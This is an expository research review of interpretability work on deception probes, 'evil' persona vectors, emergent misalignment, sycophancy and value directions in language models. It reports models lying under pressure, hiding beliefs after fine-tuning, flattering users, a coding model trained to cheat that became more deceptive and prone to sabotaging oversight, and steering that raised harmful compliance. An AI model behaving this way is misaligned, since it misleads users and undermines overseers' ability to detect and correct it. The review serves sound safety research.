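Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect intent instead of falsehood. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model sees a prompt to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the same statement in both cases. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. It doesn't use the last five tokens, so that it can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true.

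Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The researchers then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive replies.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe overall | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

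The last figure is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best targeted probe after seeing the test results. But the gain was large on a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than chance, while a probe aimed at lying under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each of those nine therefore contains a clear signal that general probes miss, though some of it may come from quirks of the dataset.

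*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception, where the prompt told Llama 3.1 70B to deceive, with spontaneous deception, where the scenario only gave it a reason to. Directions computed from the replies had cosines of 0.52 between the two settings for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so about a fifth to a quarter of each direction's squared length lies along its counterpart. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. But a probe trained to tell instructed fabrication, omission and honesty apart recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

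At the last token of the prompt, the cosines between the instructed and spontaneous directions were 0.05 and 0.01, and a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. Yet directions from that token worked best for steering. Subtracting the instructed direction cut the average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 50 to 17, and subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it to 14. As with refusal, nearly orthogonal directions can have similar effects on behaviour.

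The strongest evidence for a common deception signal comes from *Rift* (2026). A probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other model families, and transfer also held across languages and methods of eliciting the lie. This shows that many lies have something in common, but they may also differ in other ways, and the common part may not cover deception by true statements.

Berger used 97 questions to test whether truth probing detects answers that mislead without being false. For example, a model asked what industry Broadcom operates in could mislead by answering that the company originally made LEDs. A truth probe for Llama flagged 84% of lies, 54% of misleading non-falsehoods and 23% of honest answers. After training on statements placed in a dialogue, the probe flagged 74% of the misleading answers and 7% of the honest ones.

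Fine-tuning can make lies harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as their knowledge of the user's gender, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they still had the hidden belief. The intent probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median accuracy of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which reads activations after the question "did you lie?", reached 0.65. When the lying came from a prompt instead, median accuracy for detectors that did not read the reasoning was 0.81–0.85. The new probe also performed well when the researchers used a prompt to produce the gender-hiding behaviour, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its low accuracy.

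### Is honesty simple enough to be a part?

These results make the claim that "harmlessness includes honesty" ambiguous. Suppose harmlessness has a cosine of 0.37 with an instructed honesty direction, and that direction has a cosine of 0.52 with a spontaneous one. The angles are about 68 and 59 degrees, so the angle between harmlessness and spontaneous honesty could be anywhere from 9 to 127 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine between −0.60 and 0.99.

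This ambiguity affects the best available data on harmlessness. Nghiem and colleagues took their honesty direction from instructed honesty, at the last token before the reply. At that token, Luikham found almost no overlap between instructed honesty and spontaneous deception. The direction may still steer spontaneous behaviour, but its weight in a regression would be weak evidence of whether harmlessness contains uninstructed honesty.

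It is also not obvious where to stop dividing. Deception splits into instructed and spontaneous forms, and each of those splits into fabrication and omission. A theory of atomic features would identify the smallest parts, but tests of that theory so far don't cover honesty.

A defender of decomposition can reply that honesty may count as a part of harmlessness even if it has parts of its own. On this view, honesty only has to be simpler than harmlessness and stable enough for one direction to represent it in every context.

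The reply is right in principle, and the truth of simple factual statements nearly meets the standard. In the middle layers, the direction for truth also works on negated statements. It transfers between topics, even between arithmetic and geography, though changing the prompt can still turn it by nearly 90 degrees. But literal truth is a poor candidate for part of harmlessness, since correct instructions for making a poison are true.

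Honest conduct is a better candidate, but its directions are much less stable. Truth probes nearly fail on sycophantic lying, and intent probes fail on lying that comes from fine-tuning. Honest conduct also isn't clearly simpler than harmlessness. The directions for different kinds of deception have cosines of 0.44 to 0.52, about as low as the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between categories of refusal, although the models and contrasts differ. The evidence on honesty therefore doesn't yet support the reply.

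A test of harmlessness could use separate directions for instructed, spontaneous and sycophantic dishonesty instead of a single honesty direction. It could measure how much of harmlessness each direction explains alone and how much all three explain together, and compare the results with those for the same number of directions for an unrelated trait. If all three explain similar shares and receive weights of the same sign, the differences within honesty may not matter much for this purpose. If only one explains a substantial share, the claim that honesty is part of harmlessness should be limited to that kind of honesty.

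## Evil and broad misalignment

Researchers include deception among the faults that define an "evil" language model. Evil is a useful test case because a model can become evil in two ways. Someone can instruct it to be evil, in which case the instructions define the term. It can also turn broadly bad after training on narrow data, such as faulty code, without anyone defining evil. If models have a single broad direction for evil, it should appear in both cases, whichever narrow data was used for training.

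### How researchers extract an "evil" vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes an automated method by Runjin Chen and colleagues for finding the direction of a character trait, which they call a persona vector. Given the trait's name and a short description, the pipeline writes prompts that elicit the trait and its opposite, collects the model's replies, and takes the difference in mean activations between the two sets. Adding the evil vector to Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B made them talk about unethical acts. Activations also moved along the vector just before an evil reply began, so this movement could be used to predict the reply.

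Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OLMo-3 7B in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They combined 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction to be evil. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only replies that passed on both. They then averaged the activations over the reply tokens.

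The evil persona is defined as a character who actively harms or manipulates people through deception and cruelty, so the definition already names candidate parts. Suppose a model represents manipulation and cruelty as orthogonal directions and has no separate direction for evil. If 60% of the evil replies are manipulative, 40% are cruel and the harmless replies are neither, the evil vector is 0.6 times the manipulation direction plus 0.4 times the cruelty direction. The two traits fully account for this vector, but only because the description included them. If different prompts produced 20% manipulative and 80% cruel replies, the new evil vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the old one.

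Real evil replies do vary in this way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o label the replies used to build their vectors with psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm after wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm from wounded pride or ideals was rare throughout training, which the researchers attribute partly to their prompts. Harm for pleasure became more common early in training. These four are subtypes of evil, whereas deception is closer to an aspect of it.

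The evil vector appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, whereas most of the model's refusal direction formed during assistant training. Evil vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. But the persona vectors changed direction considerably during training, and the earliest had cosines of only about 0.3 with their final versions (an explained share of 0.09). So effective steering again doesn't show that two vectors are the same. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues think the two may be intertwined.

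### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it depends on the apparent intent behind the code.

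Code is not essential. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. (Anthropic likewise found that training on wrong maths answers raised evil, sycophancy and hallucination together.)

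Fine-tuning on bad advice might strengthen a single direction for evil, which then affects the model's answers on every topic. Or it might strengthen several separate traits, because bad advice may be false, reckless and harmful at once.

### Is there one misalignment direction?

The main evidence for a general direction comes from Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), who extracted a difference-in-means direction from each of several misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between directions from different training datasets were mostly above 0.8.

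Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data in two 32-billion-parameter models. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code without changing the content.

| Model | Data for the two fine-tunes | Average cosine over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
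| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The 0.80 for aesthetic preferences is good evidence of something general, because unusual musical taste is harmless. But when the same medical advice was given in two formats, each resulting direction explained only 0.21 of the other, so part of the supposed misalignment direction depends on the form of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in behaviour. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the apparent recovery was largely due to differences in response length.

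Noise could explain some of the low cosines, because changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average, and a direction from a mildly misaligned model is probably less reliable. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, Li and colleagues found that deleting the model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while deleting the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Noise does not explain these results. Since deleting a random direction usually does almost nothing, the insecure-code direction seems to matter in the medical model, but not as the source of its misalignment.

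Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models gave more evil replies to prompts that resembled the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the reply was −0.73. They argue that this counts against a general evil persona, because models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. The average correlation for those four models was −0.08, but individual values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. The distance result is also compatible with a single direction that becomes more active on familiar prompts. The low cosines are stronger evidence against a single direction.

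### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a common cause in Qwen 2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference between the two prompts. The resulting subspaces for pairs of domains had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1.

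Nadaf compares this overlap with 0.00078 for random subspaces, but that is the weak k/d baseline. The same procedure applied to writing style gave a higher overlap, 0.801, so strong overlap between domains isn't specific to harmful personas. However, the common persona subspace lay mostly outside the common style subspace, with an overlap of 0.182.

The causal results are more impressive. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. A model that never learns to give bad advice has nothing to generalize from, so the experiment doesn't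 isolate a cause specific to broad misalignment. The persona subspace also has several dimensions, so it could represent several traits.

A shared direction can also be the strongest in one case and weaker in another. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) broke down the activation differences for toxic text and for insecure code into their main components, and found that the strongest component for toxic text closely matched the second strongest for insecure code.

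Two datasets could shift a model in very similar directions even if evil is a mixture of separate traits. Suppose the directions for dishonesty, recklessness and contempt are at right angles to each other. If medical data strengthens these traits by 1, 1 and 0.5, and financial data strengthens them by 1, 0.5 and 1, the two overall shifts have a cosine of 0.89. The cosine is high because both datasets strengthen nearly the same mixture, so the direction they share would be a sum of traits.

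### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues used an SAE to look for more specific changes in GPT-4o. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 of which could be active on each token. They ranked the latents by how much their activity rose in nine misaligned models, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

The strongest latent, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

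This is good evidence for a common cause, though the researchers chose the latent because it worked across many misaligned models. The other nine latents complicate this explanation because several concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction, and another responds to understatement. Their decoder directions were more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they were not equivalent.

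The latents also had different effects. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a latent for satire could increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, whereas those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent. No model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single latent.

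Another result suggests that a trait can change without broad misalignment. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment measure but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona latent also became more active, so the latent either tracks something broader than the misalignment score does or responds to misalignment earlier.

The toxic persona latent could be a compound, like the "blue square" latent, because villains in fiction are often cruel, contemptuous and dishonest at once. If so, its wide effects would come from adding several traits at the same time.

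### Separate features for sarcasm and manipulation

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained one version of each model on bad medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes caused by the subject matter. Training on bad advice strengthened latents for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, deception, manipulation and role-play. It weakened latents for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

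Most of the 200 latents that rose furthest in each field had no obvious connection to alignment. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and picked about 30 candidates per model, favouring harmful, manipulative or sarcastic ones, so the list of traits partly reflects what they were looking for. The steering results are less open to this objection, because steering with about 20% of the candidates produced misaligned answers, while steering with random latents from the same lists almost never did.

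A latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt: megalomania, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

Subtracting the latents that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not suppress it across fields. It should have if all these latents contained a common evil direction. Subtracting Gemma 2's megalomania latent, however, cut misalignment to nearly 1% in all three fields. Strengthening the safety-related latents that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. So there seem to be several ways to make a model misaligned, and losing good traits may matter as much as gaining bad ones.

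### Measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a few open-ended questions and report one number, the share of answers that a judge model rates as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

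They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each and tested the results on 3,202 items, leaving out items from the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore scores 0.5, because it covers half of the possible increase. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

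| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B have similar overall scores, but fine-tuning made Qwen much more sycophantic and Gemma more deceptive. Gemma 4 31B changed almost only in deception. Matched fine-tunes on good answers had an average overall score of −0.023, so the bad content of the data caused most of the change.

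Domingues and colleagues also gave each of the 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. On these questions, 1,317 pairs of models had identical misalignment rates. In the median pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28, compared with 0.07 from sampling error. About 50 models sharing one score would account for that many pairs, and that score was probably 0. So this comparison mostly shows that the usual questions miss a lot in models that seem unaffected. For example, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Models with high misalignment rates had more similar behaviour profiles.

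### Effective dimension

Despite these differences, the eight behaviours were strongly correlated. Domingues and colleagues computed the correlation between every two behaviours and then the eigenvalues of the resulting 8 × 8 table. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one independent pattern of change. The effective dimension is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₈²)

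D ranges from 1, when the eight behaviours always rise and fall together and only one eigenvalue is above zero, to 8, when they are uncorrelated and all the eigenvalues are equal. The measured value was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after the researchers shuffled the data.

The first component, which raises all eight behaviours, accounts for 77.5% of the variance. The second accounts for 9.8% and is mostly deception, and the third accounts for 4.1% and is mostly CBRN. The effective dimension of 1.63 carries largely the same information as these shares. It corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.75 between two behaviours, and if all eight behaviours were equally correlated at that level, the first component would account for about 78% of the variance.

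Models with the same overall rate can have different profiles even though one component dominates. The main reason is that Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before they calculated the correlations. If insecure code mainly increases discrimination and maths data mainly increases deception, this step removes that difference. The 1.63 therefore measures variation among models trained on the same data, and these models vary greatly in how much they change overall, from 0.001 to 0.565. The comparison of profiles, however, keeps the differences between datasets.

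The remaining 22.5% of the variance is also enough to produce large gaps between models. The square root of 0.225 is 0.47, so outside the first component, behaviours still vary by almost half their full standard deviation. The models' average hallucination scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the other behaviours vary as much, the part outside the first component has a standard deviation of about 0.10. If two models had the same position on the first component, the largest of their eight gaps would then typically be about 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Domingues and colleagues found.

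Deception is the behaviour most clearly separate from the others. It rose in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets, yet it was less correlated with the overall score than any other behaviour except CBRN. The original models were already deceptive on 40–70% of the items. Dishonesty can increase when little else does, which matters because honesty is one of the main candidate parts of harmlessness.

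### Why correlated behaviour does not show a shared direction

EMERGE correlates behaviours across models with different activation spaces, so its results can't show that any one model contains a direction common to those behaviours. Suppose deception, discrimination and sycophancy have perpendicular directions in every model. If fine-tuning moves one model by 0.1 along each direction and another by 0.5 along each, the three behaviours will be perfectly correlated across the models, with an effective dimension of 1. The correlation would come from differences in how readily the models learn from fine-tuning.

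This may be what happened with Qwen3.8 27B, which hardly changed on any behaviour. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small additions to some of the weights, left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged. Including such a model raises the correlations between all eight behaviours, but the increase is not evidence about how models represent evil.

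The training data can have the same effect. Dangerous medical advice is both false and harmful, so learning from it could strengthen separate directions for falsehood and harm. General damage to the model's abilities may also contribute, but it seems to be a minor factor, since changes in ability had correlations of only −0.04 to −0.27 with the four behaviours scored against a reference answer.

Weak correlations would be inconclusive too. A model that already deceives on most items has little room to get worse, so a shared direction could become stronger without much visible change in deception. Researchers would have to extract a direction for each behaviour in one model, remove what the directions share, and test whether all eight behaviours decline to find out whether they have a common direction.

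### Harmful conduct and self-description

An evil character in a story usually behaves badly and, if honest, would probably describe itself as evil. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models are consistent in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets, then had each model answer each of 350 questions ten times. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

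| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

All six models were harmful, but three identified as misaligned and the other three always identified as aligned. The pattern also appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers from alternatives. The model trained on financial advice picked out 99% of its most harmful answers, while the model trained on insecure code picked out 14%. The split was only partial, because on a questionnaire the three models that identified as aligned still rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

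Data format can't fully explain the split, because legal advice and insecure code had the same effect on self-description. The three datasets that changed self-description come from a single earlier study, so something else about how those researchers wrote the data may be responsible.

In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues extracted one direction for harmful conduct and another for self-assessment. The two were nearly orthogonal in all the models, including those in which harmful conduct and self-description were correlated. If this result holds up, it is a direct example of correlated behaviours with separate directions. However, a cosine near zero is weak evidence of independence, and the two directions came from different tasks. A change of task alone can change a direction, as happened with the truth probes.

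### One cause or a bundle of traits?

The case for a common cause of misalignment is strongest for models trained on bad advice in ordinary conversation. Their misalignment directions are very similar, and the same latent becomes active in all of them. Adjusting it can produce or suppress misalignment. These models therefore probably share something internally beyond a list of independent traits. Evil vectors also appear early in pretraining, so fine-tuning may strengthen something already present.

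But a single cause should work the same way whatever the training data, and it doesn't. Training on insecure code and on medical advice gave nearly perpendicular directions, and deleting one of them made the other model worse. Deception can increase with little change in other traits, and harmful conduct can change while the model's description of itself stays the same. These results favour the view that broad misalignment is a bundle of traits that bad training data tends to strengthen together.

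Many kinds of bad conduct probably share a component, perhaps the voice of a hostile or careless character, and each training dataset strengthens it along with its own set of narrower traits. This mixed account fits best because the shared component would explain why one score captures so much of the damage, and the narrower traits would explain why the profiles differ between datasets.

These studies leave open whether the shared component is itself a sum of simpler trait directions, because none reports how much of an evil vector lies in the span of directions for cruelty, manipulation and deception. The seven-trait study of emergent misalignment, which found moderate cosines between harmlessness and related traits, comes closest to this test. For evil, the trait directions would have to come from data written without the word "evil" or its usual definition. Otherwise, the prompts could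 introduce the components that the test is meant to find.

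## Personality traits, sycophancy and a common good-bad axis

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. It is one of the few broad faults for which researchers have proposed a specific breakdown into simpler traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggest that a model's sycophancy direction is a combination of directions for ordinary personality traits.

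### Sycophancy as a sum

The traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each has four narrower facets. Flexibility is a facet of agreeableness, sentimentality of emotionality, and inquisitiveness of openness. One of the paper's five formulas combines these three:

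sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

The reasoning is that a flexible speaker gives way easily, a sentimental one responds to the other person's feelings, and an incurious one doesn't question what they say. Adding this vector should make a model agree more often, especially with emotional statements, and subtracting it should make it disagree politely. Another formula, social self-esteem + patience − modesty, describes a more calculating speaker who flatters people to gain status.

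The formulas are meant as different routes to sycophancy, which complicates any test. If half the sycophantic examples in a dataset follow the first formula and half follow the second, the difference in means will be the average of the two formulas. If the six facets are at right angles, this average has a cosine of only 0.71 with each formula, so each formula would explain half of the sycophancy direction even if the theory were exactly right.

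The experiments so far are much simpler than the theory. Jain and colleagues wrote 200 contrasting pairs of texts for sycophancy and for each of the six broad traits, and computed difference-in-means directions in four small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They then measured the cosine between the sycophancy direction and each trait direction. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also had a notable cosine with honesty-humility, which Jain and colleagues attribute to modesty.

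These results fit the formulas poorly. All five formulas contain a facet of agreeableness, and only two contain a facet of extraversion. The status-seeking formula subtracts modesty, but the explanation for the honesty-humility result requires modesty to increase sycophancy. That result is also the opposite of the pattern in people, where low scorers on honesty-humility flatter others to get what they want. It also conflicts with the seven-trait study by Nghiem and colleagues, in which the directions for honesty and three other good traits had negative cosines, on average, with a group that included sycophancy. Still, a facet can behave differently from the broad trait it belongs to, so the cosines don't refute the formulas.

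A full test would need a direction for each of the 24 facets, a regression of sycophancy on them, a comparison with mismatched facets, and steering experiments. The formulas would have to stay fixed, because there are 16,192 ways to add or subtract three of 24 facets and some will fit well by chance. Jain and colleagues planned to compare each formula with the sycophancy direction, add and delete the combined vectors, and check whether the two routes produce different styles of agreement. The larger studies below extract hundreds of trait directions, but none includes this regression.

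### Competence and warmth

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 traits from Qwen 2.5 7B. Each trait was a scale with two poles, such as cruel and kind. The researchers used a system prompt to make the model play a fictional character known for one of the poles, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and had it respond to ten scenarios designed to bring out the difference between the poles. A judge model filtered out responses that didn't clearly show the intended pole. The researchers then took the difference in means between the poles as the trait's direction.

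The first principal component of the 385 directions accounted for 37% of their variance and separated knowledgeable from ignorant, diligent from lazy and precise from vague. The second accounted for 22% and separated warm from cold, kind from cruel and joyful from miserable. No other component reached 10%. Geng and colleagues interpret the first two as competence and warmth, the two dimensions that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another.

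These shares imply that the trait directions overlap a lot. If the directions have equal lengths and a mean near zero, the average squared cosine between them is the sum of the squared shares. The first two components contribute 0.37² + 0.22², or about 0.19, to this sum, so a typical cosine has a magnitude of at least 0.43. Its sign depends only on which pole of each scale comes first.

The overlap also resembles the way people group traits. Volunteers had given more than 77 million ratings of fictional characters on the same kinds of scales, which show, for example, how often brave characters are also stubborn. The similarities between traits in these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the similarities between the model's directions. Excluding pairs of traits from the same cluster of near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.71.

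This is good evidence that trait directions share components, but not that they share a single one for goodness. Knowledge and kindness are both good, and early research on people described separate intellectual and social good-bad axes. Principal components are always at right angles, so a direction for kindness could have a large warmth component and no competence component. The order of these two components also depends on which traits are listed. Adding a hundred more moral adjectives would increase warmth's share of the variance even if the model stayed the same.

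The competence component may partly reflect writing style. One of the scales with a large weight on it contrasts a big vocabulary with a small one, and the activations are averaged over whole responses. A further experiment also points to this. Geng and colleagues used the directions to score 256 new characters from their quoted lines, and the median correlation with human ratings was 0.33 across all 385 traits. The failures were mostly characters whose personality differs from how they speak. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people see him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined.

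### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act as each of 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and computed the average activation for each role. In all three models, the first principal component of these averages ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant.

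With no role to play, the models were close to the consultants' end of the first component. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles on each component, they were 0.03 from that end, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the model's average activation in its default persona, which they call the Assistant, minus the average over all the roles. The cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

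They repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each one. Four to seven components accounted for 70% of the variance. The table lists some of the traits closest to each end of the first component.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious | edgy, whimsical, mercurial |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental |
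| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious | flippant, impulsive, petty |

The three lists match the professional manner that companies train assistants to have better than they match moral goodness or social warmth. They also resemble the competence component in Qwen 2.5, which had diligence and precision at one end. Moral goodness describes this component poorly because whimsy isn't a vice and a cruel person can be calm and methodical. Social warmth fits Llama fairly well but not the other two models. In Qwen, the contrast between benevolent, forgiving traits and cynical, callous ones appears on the third component.

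The role experiments separate goodness from resemblance to the Assistant more directly. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often. Distance from the Assistant still predicted harm to some extent. When a model received a harmful request after playing a role, the absolute correlation between its position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52.

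The axis also causally affects the model's behavior. Lu and colleagues kept activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end, which cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with little or no loss on tests of ability. But a direction can help make a model harmless without representing harmlessness, because moving the model out of the demon role, or any other role in which it has stopped refusing, will reduce harm.

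### A circle of values

A good-bad axis ranks one end above the other, but people also face choices between good things. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle that does not rank them. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. For example, benevolence is next to universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and across from achievement.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether directions for these values form the circle in Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected responses to thousands of real user queries, some with a system prompt promoting a value and some without. In each condition, they took the difference in means between responses that expressed the value and responses that didn't. This gave two directions per value, and they computed the main axis the two shared.

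Two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes, and values from the same part of Schwartz's circle were close together. The positions explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the theoretical layout for four broad groups of values. The match for the ten individual values was weaker but better than chance.

The circle is evidence that value directions have a structure that a single axis can't capture. The directions could still share a component that the circle doesn't show, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the vectors first. If all ten vectors contained the same general approval component, this step would remove it and leave the circle unchanged.

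### A direction for what the model prefers

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for general approval in the tasks that models choose. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks, recorded which one each model chose to do, and fitted a score for each task to explain the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activation at the end of the task's text. The probe's weight vector is the "preference vector". In Gemma, the predicted scores correlated with the measured ones at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of the training data.

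The vector responded to more than tasks. It scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. It also scored benign requests higher than harmful ones. A prompt such as "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese. These results suggest that truth, harmlessness and ordinary liking share an evaluative component.

However, which conversations scored as good depended on the persona. The researchers gave Gemma matched pairs of conversations in which the assistant had already fulfilled either a harmful or a benign request. On average, the harmful ones scored 4.52 points lower under the default persona but 1.15 points higher under an evil persona. Scores from a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model didn't flip, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the change. The flip was clear only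 at the end of the assistant's reply in Gemma. The gap shrank but didn't reverse at the end of the user's message in Gemma, or at either position in Qwen.

Steering experiments support the same interpretation. When the researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the other's, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative steering strength to 99% at the most positive. Adding the vector throughout a conversation made an evil persona more evil. It also raised the default persona's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, the opposite of what a direction for moral goodness should do.

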